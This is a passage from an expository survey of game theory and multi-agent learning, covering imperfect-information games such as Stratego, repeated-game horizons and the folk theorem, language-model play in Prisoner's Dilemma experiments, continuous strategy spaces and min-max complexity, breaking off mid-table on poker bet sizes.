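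Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The $\alpha$ term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, such as uniform random play, which helps stop the cycling. The $\eta$ term keeps each step small. Standard single-agent methods such as PPO contain similar components.

The comparison covered five two-player zero-sum games: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, yet Rudolph and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds. They compared three generic policy-gradient methods with one method each from fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and with R-NaD, the method behind an earlier Stratego program. For each combination of game and algorithm, they tried 50 settings with three random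 seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones, either in exploitability or in direct matches. The methods based on CFR and double oracle were mostly far behind, while fictitious play and R-NaD matched the generic methods in a few cases. This is good evidence that hidden information alone is no reason to dismiss PPO, but it does not show that PPO is best in general. Four of the five games are similar to each other, only one method from each specialised family was tested though dozens of variants exist, and longer training might have changed the ranking. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their idea as a hypothesis.

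Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so a method that tracks a probability for each possibility is out of the question. DeepMind's DeepNash, which *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, did without search for this reason. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a stronger program, Ataraxos, at a small fraction of the cost:

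| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3.0 to 4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Demonstration games at a World Championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Ataraxos learns by self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both during training. Before each move it searches, without using public belief states. A network trained on self-play games generates likely identities for the hidden pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves from these samples, then makes one more regularised update to its policy for that move only. Search added about 120 Elo points. When search ran without the penalty that keeps the updated policy close to the trained one, the program rated about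 360 points lower than with no search.

In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. That makes the result more impressive, but the match doesn't measure exploitability, which nobody can calculate exactly for a game this size. DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

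Sokota and colleagues used the same approach to set new records in Hanabi, which is cooperative, and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used an even simpler method for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They trained a policy with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

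The label "imperfect information" is therefore not enough to choose an algorithm. It means that the policy may have to randomise and that a position may have no value independent of the players' beliefs. The choice of method depends more on how much information is hidden and what kind of evidence the researcher needs. Researchers can calculate the equilibrium for Kuhn poker. For heads-up hold'em, public belief states are practical and come with a convergence proof. For Stratego, the best available method samples the hidden pieces, and the evidence for it is the games it has won.

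## Time horizon: one-shot, repeated and long games

Gemp and colleagues list four values for time: one-shot, repeated, infinite and extensive-form. The first three describe a game's length, but they overlap because a repeated game can go on forever. Extensive form, as noted earlier, is a way of writing a game down. A description of how a game unfolds in time needs to include how many rounds there are, whether the same players face the same payoffs in each round, whether actions change what is possible later, and whether the players know which round is the last.

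| Game | Length | Same payoffs each round? | Do actions change what is possible later? | Do players know the last round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, once | 1 round | only one round | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ten rounds announced | 10 rounds | yes | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 80% chance of another round | 5 rounds on average | yes | no | no |
| Chess | until mate, resignation or a draw | no | yes | no, it depends on the moves |
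| Commons Harvest | many steps | no | yes, bare patches stay bare | only if someone tells them |

The mathematics of infinite games with discounting also applies to games with an uncertain end. If each round is followed by another with probability $\gamma$, the second round happens with probability $\gamma$, the third with probability $\gamma^2$, and so on. A player's expected total payoff is therefore the same as in an endless game with discount factor $\gamma$. The game lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds on average.

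### The Prisoner's Dilemma at three horizons

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players defect if they play once. They also defect in every round if they know in advance that they will play ten. In round 10, there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing later and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends up with 10 points, but would have had 30 if both had always cooperated. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a donation game, in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help someone else.

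This argument is backward induction, applied to rounds instead of moves. It shows that constant defection is the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning that the players' strategies remain best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This holds for any fixed number of rounds, even 1,000.

If the end is uncertain, there is no last round from which to start. The players can then use *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, and defect for ever after that. If both follow it, each expects a total of $3/(1-\gamma)$. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

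$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \geq 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \gamma \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The threat is credible because once both players defect forever, neither gains by being the only one to return to cooperation. At $\gamma = 1/2$, the game lasts only two rounds on average, but because the players don't know when it will end, it can support cooperation that a game with an announced length of 1,000 rounds cannot.

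### The folk theorem

Constant defection is still an equilibrium when the end is uncertain, but there are many others. The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, covers the payoffs these equilibria can produce. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of play are the payoffs of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in 1986. With three or more players, their version needs an extra condition that makes it possible to punish one player without punishing everyone equally.

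A player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets at least 1 per round, whatever the other player does. So the theorem covers some very unfair arrangements. For example, suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, but A defects and B cooperates in even rounds. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, B does best to follow it as long as $\gamma$ is at least about 0.84. At $\gamma = 0.9$, equal cooperation, permanent defection and this regular exploitation are all equilibria.

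The folk theorem explains how self-interested players can cooperate but doesn't predict that they will. Reporting that agents reached an equilibrium of a long repeated game rules out very little about how they behave.

The threats also require players to know what the others did. If each report of a move is wrong 10% of the time, two grim-trigger players have only a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm. More forgiving strategies do better when reports are unreliable. Threats are also less targeted in large groups. In the ten-player fund described earlier, a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also takes $0.30 per round from everybody else.

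### Cooperation before a known end

Players can sometimes cooperate even when they know which round is the last. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that this depends on how many equilibria a single round has. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, so the players have nothing to threaten each other with in the last round.

Suppose we add a third action, "fight", and both players get −2 if either of them fights. Mutual defection and mutual fighting are then both equilibria of a single round, since if only one player stops fighting, both still get −2. With two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2, but to fight in round 2 if anyone defected in round 1. Keeping the agreement gives each player 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting in round 1 gives 5 − 2 = 3. With ten rounds, they can cooperate in the first nine and get 28 each. Benoit and Krishna proved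 that, under fairly general conditions, long finite games of this kind have nearly as many equilibrium payoffs as endless ones.

David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that doubt about the other player can have a similar effect. Suppose A thinks that B might be committed to *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in round 1 and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, A gets 14 by always defecting and 32 by cooperating nine times and then defecting. If B always defects instead, A loses only 1 point by trying cooperation once. Cooperating at first is therefore worthwhile if A puts the probability of tit-for-tat above 1 in 19, or about 5%. This gives a player who is not committed to tit-for-tat a reason to imitate one who is, at least until the end is near.

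### How people respond

Pedro Dal Bó tested in 2005 whether people care about an uncertain end or only about the number of rounds. Some participants knew the number of rounds in advance, and others played games that continued with a fixed probability. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, reprint the share of choices that were cooperative:

| Expected number of rounds | Known end | Uncertain end |
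|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% |

With one round, the known-end and uncertain-end conditions are the same game, and people behaved almost identically in both. In longer games with the same expected length, they cooperated more when the end was uncertain. Theory correctly predicts this difference but not how much people cooperate. In four-round games with a known end, they cooperated about a fifth of the time, while backward induction predicts no cooperation. Cooperation in such games often collapses near the end. According to *SODE* (2026), a study of social behaviour in language-model agents, people also start defecting in earlier rounds as they gain experience, so they seem to learn part of the backward-induction argument by playing.

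Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's 2018 survey covers experiments on repeated games in which players don't know which round will be the last. It found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone doesn't lead most of them to cooperate. Cooperation becomes common when it also has the higher expected payoff for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

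One way to check this is to assume that the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect always. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is then at least as good as constant defection if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \geq \left(5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which requires $\gamma \geq 0.6$ instead of 0.5. The extra 0.1 covers the risk of cooperating with someone who defects in the first round.

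Behaviour can vary a lot even when $\gamma$ is well above both thresholds. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people each played seven repeated games, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Mutual cooperation paid 30 and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. Grim trigger is an equilibrium here if $\gamma$ is at least 0.35, and it passes the stricter test if $\gamma$ is at least 0.65.

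People who played against GPT-5.2 without communication cooperated in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more. The payoffs and the horizon were the same throughout, so the horizon made cooperation possible but doesn't explain the increase. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talking to the AI increased cooperation mainly by helping people settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

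### Language models in repeated games

In the first prominent tests, the horizon had little effect on how language models played. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, even when the opponent cooperated in every remaining round. In further tests, GPT-4 didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when the probability of another round varied. The models had to answer with a single token, roughly a word or part of a word, so they couldn't reason in writing before choosing.

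Programs simpler than language models can respond more like people to the chance of another round. Anwar and Georgalos describe a comparison by Kasberger and colleagues between people and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The probability of another round and the reward for cooperation influenced people and the algorithm in the same way. In an earlier version of that work, two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates and hardly responded to either factor.

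Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The prompt gave the models the probability that the match would end after each round and asked them to explain each move before making it. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them.

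| Chance of ending after each round | $\gamma$ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Grim trigger can support cooperation in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini's behaviour fits this, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most where it had the least reason to. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance of ending but still cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed along the way. In the 75% tournament, for example, Gemini and a strategy that opens with a defection eventually took over the whole population. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but a drop from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss.

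Newer models differ most in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten-round cooperation games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9 and dropped to zero in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

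The best strategy depends on the opponent, so none of these patterns is simply more rational than the others. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points, the maximum possible. Cooperating throughout, which ignores the end of the game, earns 30, and defecting throughout, which treats every round as the last, earns 14. Affonso's results for the frontier models come from one trial per combination of game and fixed opponent, so they show the broad pattern better than the exact rates.

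A model may respond to whether a game's end is fixed or uncertain without reasoning backward from the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests this with Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common pot paid 0.4 to each member. People in this game start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models gave more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed, yet did not cut back in an announced last round. Teo concludes that they recognise a type of game but don't work out its consequences round by round. That may be true of Qwen 2.5, but Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in round 10 shows that it doesn't hold for every model.

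### What the players know about the end

Every experiment ends, but players can only plan for the end if they know when it will come. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents choose in each period whether to attack, and the first attack ends the game. The code allows at most ten periods, but the agents are told in the prompt that the number is unknown, so for them the game has an uncertain end.

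Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected one of their own benchmarks. Their models played exactly 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first version of the paper treated cooperation as a departure from backward induction. They later withdrew this comparison because players can't reason back from a last round they don't know about. The models cooperated about 90% of the time right through round 15, which can be equilibrium behaviour if they expected the game to continue.

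Not telling agents the horizon doesn't produce neutral behaviour either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents without this information seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and that the behaviour depended heavily on the model. An experiment's horizon therefore includes both the actual stopping rule and what the prompt says about it, and a reader needs both to interpret the results.

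### When actions change the future

In a repeated game, only the players' memories connect one round to the next. In a long game with changing states, an action can also change the payoffs available in later rounds. Suppose two people share an apple patch that gives each of them one apple per round. Either can strip it and take five apples, after which nothing grows. If both strip it at the same time, each gets 2.5.

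With an announced last round, both players strip the patch in that round. In the round before, waiting is worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and stripping is worth 5, so both strip it then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A single owner would wait until the last round, so the early collapse comes from having a second player. If the end is uncertain, waiting is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least 5 if $\gamma$ is 0.8 or more. The players then need no threats, because whoever strips the patch also loses its future harvests.

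Most simulated worlds are more complicated still, because no single action counts as "cooperate" or "defect". An agent turns left, steps forward or picks an apple, and whether it is cooperating only becomes clear from many such actions. Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced *sequential social dilemmas* in 2017 to deal with this. In their approach, cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy:

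1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks others, and use it to sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones.
2. Let policies of each kind play each other, and record the average total rewards in a table with two rows and two columns.
3. Check whether the table is a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection, better than cooperating alone, and better on average than taking turns to exploit each other. There must also be a reason to defect, either greed or fear.

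In the simulated world Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. They also fired more often when they had a higher discount factor, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the opposite effect, since a higher discount factor makes cooperation easier to sustain there.

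How hard a policy is to learn also affects whether agents cooperate. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where defecting takes skill because agents have to aim a beam. They defected less in Wolfpack, a hunting game in which two wolves earn more if they are close together when they catch the prey, so cooperating takes skill. A payoff table can't explain this difference because it doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

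The result also depends on the measure chosen in step 1. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) studies a game in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins, and tracks the share of each player's coins that matched its own colour. That measure works when taking the other player's coins is the only way to do harm, but in Gathering an agent could pick its fair share of apples and still be aggressive.

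### Training time and memory

Training can involve thousands of plays of a one-shot game. Baumann trained two learners over 4,000 episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they learned to defect. Each learner's policy was just a probability of cooperating, so it could not punish a defection in the previous episode the way grim trigger would in a repeated game.

Baumann then added a planning agent whose game was the learners' training itself. It could give the learners extra rewards or penalties, and it anticipated how these would change their policies. The planning agent led the learners to cooperate in every matrix game Baumann tested. After Baumann switched it off, cooperation lasted another 4,000 episodes in some games but not in others.

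An agent's memory limits which strategies it can use within a game. Tit-for-tat needs only the other player's last move. Grim trigger can also be played with one round of memory, by cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous round. Gradual, which responds to each new defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, needs a count for the whole match. In the tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros, matches could last 30 rounds but the language models saw at most 20 past moves, so in the longest matches they could not have kept this count from the prompt alone.

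Experiments sometimes change the horizon and the memory together. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares 100 rounds with one partner to 100 rounds with changing partners. Without a way to pass on reputations, 100 rounds with strangers are closer to 100 one-shot games than to one long game. With changing partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Both agents had memory when the partner was fixed, but only one had it when partners changed. A difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the shorter relationship, the partner's lack of memory, or both.

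In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) gave their agents a memory that stores summaries of past games and retrieves the most relevant ones, but only in repeated games. This design is sensible, but it means that moving from a one-shot to a repeated game changes the players as well as the horizon. Measuring the effect of the horizon alone would require keeping the agents' memory the same and changing only the chance that they meet again.

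## Discrete and continuous states, actions and strategies

The DeepMind list classifies only states as discrete or continuous. Actions, strategies and time can also be either, and almost any combination is possible in a game. A discrete set consists of separate elements, like the squares on a chessboard, while a continuous one has no gaps, like the possible angles of a knee.

| | Discrete example | Continuous example |
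|---|---|---|
| States | positions in chess | positions and speeds of simulated footballers |
| Actions | check or bet one chip | 56 joint torques |
| Strategies | pick one of 21 programs to play Diplomacy | choose a probability of bluffing |
| Time | turns in chess | a market where firms can change prices at any moment |

In DeepMind's simulated soccer, both states and actions are continuous. In no-limit poker, the cards and turns are discrete, but a player with 20,000 chips can bet almost any whole number of them, so researchers usually treat bet sizes as continuous. *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) includes a game with continuous time but only two states and at most two actions per player. In matching pennies, everything is discrete except the probability of showing heads.

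### What finiteness guarantees

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended this to infinite strategy sets. The sets must be compact, which for a range of numbers means bounded and including its endpoints. The payoffs must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in strategy never makes them jump.

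For example, suppose Player 1 chooses a number $x$ and Player 2 a number $y$, both from 0 to 1, and Player 1 pays Player 2 the amount $(x-y)^2$. The game has no equilibrium without randomising, because Player 2 wants to move away if the numbers are equal and Player 1 wants to move closer if they differ. But both conditions hold, so the game must have an equilibrium with randomising. In it, Player 1 chooses 1/2, Player 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Player 1 pays 1/4.

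A discrete game can still be infinite, and then Nash's theorem does not apply. In the "larger number game", each player names a positive whole number and the higher one wins. However a player randomises, the opponent can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so neither player can guarantee any chance of winning above zero. A win-lose game has the minimax property when the two players' guaranteed chances of winning add up to 1. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) shows that a game keeps this property, whichever strategies are removed, exactly when no removal leaves a larger number game.

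Infinite strategy sets can remove other familiar properties. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. Gemp and colleagues note that this is not true of EigenGame, their reformulation of a standard data-analysis problem. Each player tries to choose the direction that captures the most variation in a dataset, but its payoff falls if that direction aligns with those of the other players.

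### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a zero-sum game with compact strategy sets in which the players' guarantees do not meet. Player 1 chooses $x$ and Player 2 chooses $y$, both from 0 to 1. Player 1's payoff is

- −1 if $y$ is larger than $x$ by less than 1/2,
- 0 if $y = x$ or $y = x + 1/2$,
- 1 otherwise.

Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, give optimal strategies for both sides. Player 1 can choose 0 a third of the time and 1 two thirds of the time:

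| Player 2's number | Payoff if Player 1 chose 0 | Payoff if Player 1 chose 1 | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Player 1 can therefore guarantee 1/3. Player 2 can choose 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. If Player 1 replies with 0, Player 1's average payoff is −1/7 + 0 + 4/7 = 3/7, and no other reply does better. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player has a better guarantee.

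In a game with a value, the two guarantees would be equal. Here they differ by 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, so for any pair of strategies the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 2/21. At least one player can therefore gain at least 1/21 (about 0.05), so no pair of strategies is even close to an equilibrium.

Numbers just below 1/2 cause the trouble. Suppose Player 2 chooses 1 two thirds of the time and 0.49 otherwise. Player 1 averages only 1/3 by choosing 0 or 1, but wins every time by choosing 0.495. Player 2 would then prefer 0.499 to 0.49, Player 1 would respond with 0.4995, and so on. Since there is no largest number below 1/2, the players can keep choosing higher numbers forever, much as in the larger number game.

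Small changes to the rules restore a value. Aspect and Ewerhart show that slightly increasing the distance of 1/2 in the rules gives the game a value of 1/3, and slightly decreasing it gives a value of 1/2. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, change the payoff only at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, from 1 to 0. Both players can then choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and neither gains by deviating. The lack of an equilibrium is thus rare in this family of games. But jumps in payoffs are common elsewhere, for example in auctions, where one extra cent can decide who wins.

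### Continuous states

A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, not on how or when play got there. When players discount future payoffs and there are finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium in stationary strategies always exists, a result that *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (2019) credits to Fink and Takahashi. Without discounting, one may not exist. The same paper constructs a finite two-player game without discounting in which each player only wants play to stay inside a certain set of states, and shows that it has approximate stationary equilibria but no exact one.

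Yehuda Levy showed in 2013 that discounting is not enough if the states are continuous. Andrew McLennan found an error in one of Levy's two examples, and he and Levy published a replacement in 2015. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) describes the new game. It has eight players, each with finitely many actions, and the state is a number from 0 to 1, so only the states and strategies are continuous.

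The usual existence proof fails because a stationary strategy is now a function of the state, and payoffs can jump when such functions converge. Suppose two players divide the state range from 0 to 1 into thin stripes and both play heads on every other stripe and tails on the rest, so they always match. As the stripes get thinner, each player's behaviour over any interval approaches "heads half the time". But two players who randomise independently match only half the time, so a payoff for matching drops suddenly in the limit, which violates Glicksberg's continuity condition.

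This matters for reinforcement learning because many agents choose actions from the current state alone, so they may be searching for an equilibrium that does not exist within their class of policies. An approximate equilibrium is often enough, and Levy noted that games with transitions as smooth as those in the replacement example do have approximate stationary equilibria. Levy's other example, which has deterministic transitions, does not. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) uses finite models to show that approximate equilibria exist for a broad class of games with continuous states, under smoothness conditions.

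### Neural-network policies

If a neural network with $d$ adjustable weights represents an agent's policy, choosing a policy means choosing a point in $d$-dimensional space. Gemp and colleagues point out that the agent's strategy space is then infinite, even if the game is tiny.

A network with one weight $\theta$ can play the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It defects half the time at $\theta = 0$ and 99.3% of the time at $\theta = 5$, but no finite weight makes it defect exactly 100% of the time. If both players are such networks, each can always increase its payoff by raising $\theta$, because defecting more often always gives a higher payoff. The game played over weights therefore has no exact equilibrium, although the original game has one. Glicksberg's theorem doesn't apply because the weights have no upper limit.

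The missing equilibrium is harmless here, since the players can get as close to constant defection as they like. The effect on learning is more serious, because a small change in $\theta$ changes the defection probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once the network gives an action 99% probability, gradient learning is about 25 times slower than at 50%, even if the action has become a mistake.

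Counterfactual regret minimisation and fictitious play also rely on average strategies, but averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. For example, averaging $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 10$ gives $\theta = 5$, which defects 99.3% of the time, while averaging the two defection probabilities gives 75%. Researchers who need the average strategy must keep the old networks and pick one at random, or train a new network to imitate the mixture.

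### Min-max optimisation

Training two networks against each other in a zero-sum game is a min-max problem. One player chooses $x$ to make a function $f(x,y)$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. In the obvious method, gradient descent-ascent, both players repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction helps them most. This can fail even for $f(x,y) = xy$, where the solution is $x = y = 0$. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards.

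Other methods solve this case efficiently because $xy$ is convex-concave. With the opponent's choice fixed, a player who cannot improve by a small step cannot improve by a large one either. A finite two-player zero-sum game is also convex-concave when written in terms of probabilities, but usually not when written in terms of network weights.

For functions without this property, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies a much weaker target, an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. Such a point always exists if $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\varepsilon$. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, every point with $x = y$ qualifies when $\delta^2 < \varepsilon$. At $x = y = 1/2$, the maximising player could gain 1/4 by jumping to 0 or 1, but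 a step of at most $\delta$ gains at most $\delta^2$.

Even this weak target can be hard to compute. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding such a point is PPAD-complete. They also showed that an algorithm that can only look up values and gradients of $f$ may need exponentially many lookups in the number of variables. In an ordinary minimisation problem, the number of lookups grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Each step lowers $f$, and $f$ cannot fall forever, so the process must reach a nearly flat point. In a min-max problem, the opponent's steps push $f$ back up.

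Their proof needed constraints that tie the players' choices together, so that what one player may choose depends on the other. This left open whether the problem is easier when players choose independently, as they do in most games. Three papers from 2026 settled that question:

- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is still PPAD-hard when each variable can be any number from 0 to 1, whatever the others are.
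- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, showed that the exponential number of lookups is unavoidable in this setting too. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for functions as simple as

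$$f(x,y) = x^\top Q_1 x + x^\top A y - y^\top Q_2 y + b^\top x + c^\top y.$$

A finite two-player zero-sum game needs only the term $x^\top A y$, which multiplies one player's variables by the other's. The hard cases also multiply a player's own variables together, as in $x_1 x_2$, which happens when teammates randomise separately. Bernasconi and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. But if $f$ is concave in $y$, algorithms need only time polynomial in the number of variables and $1/\varepsilon$, even if $f$ is not convex in $x$.

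These are worst-case results, and a poker-playing network is not a worst case. Gemp and colleagues report that self-play with neural networks performs well despite the lack of guarantees. The underlying game still has a convex-concave description, even if representing strategies by network weights hides it. If a training run fails to converge, the cause may therefore be how the network represents strategies rather than the game itself.

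### When a grid preserves the game

Researchers often make a continuous game finite by allowing only actions on a grid. If payoffs are continuous and the grid is fine enough, an equilibrium of the grid game is approximately an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose a player's payoff changes by at most $L$ times the change in their action, and grid points are $h$ apart. Every action is within $h/2$ of a grid point, so at an equilibrium of the grid game, no player can gain more than $Lh/2$ by leaving the grid.

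The game with payoff $(x-y)^2$ has a value of 0.25. If the players can choose only 0 or 1, the value is 0.5. Adding 1/3 and 2/3 lowers it to 0.278, and a grid with 101 equal steps gives 0.250025. A grid of 0, 1/2 and 1 gives exactly 0.25 because it includes every number that the equilibrium uses, so a small grid can be more accurate than a large one that lacks some of those numbers.

The Sion–Wolfe game behaves very differently. Aspect and Ewerhart solved it on evenly spaced grids. With an odd number of steps, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so they tried several ways of adjusting the payoffs to keep the ties:

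| Grid version | Value |
|---|---|
| Even number of steps | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Odd, original payoffs | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Odd, ties adjusted symmetrically | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Odd, adjustment favours Player 2 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| Odd, adjustment favours Player 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

These values stay the same no matter how fine the grid is. The last one lies outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7, so it does not bound what either player can guarantee in the original game.

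The grid strategies are also exploitable. With 100 steps, Player 1's optimal strategy is to choose 0 and 0.49 a fifth of the time each, and 1 otherwise. This guarantees an average payoff of 0.4 against opponents who stay on the grid, but an opponent who chooses 0.495 reduces it to 0.2. A grid with a million steps has the same problem, because the opponent can choose a number even closer to 1/2.

Player 1 would have done better to restrict only its own choices. When Aspect and Ewerhart restricted Player 1 to an even-step grid and left Player 2 unrestricted, the value was 1/3, exactly what Player 1 can guarantee in the full game. In any two-player zero-sum game, removing some of a player's own options can lower the best guarantee it finds, but that guarantee still holds in the full game. A strategy can look safer than it is if the analysis leaves out some of the opponent's options.

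### Reduced sets of bets

Poker programs face this problem with bet sizes. Suppose the pot is $100, and the opponent has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The program can beat only the worthless hand. It has solved the game for bets of $100 and $300, and it treats any other bet as the closer of the two. To make bluffing unprofitable, it calls a $100 bet half the time and a $300 bet a quarter of the time.

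| Actual bet | Program calls | Opponent's average profit from a bluff | Average extra profit with the unbeatable hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $0 | $50 |
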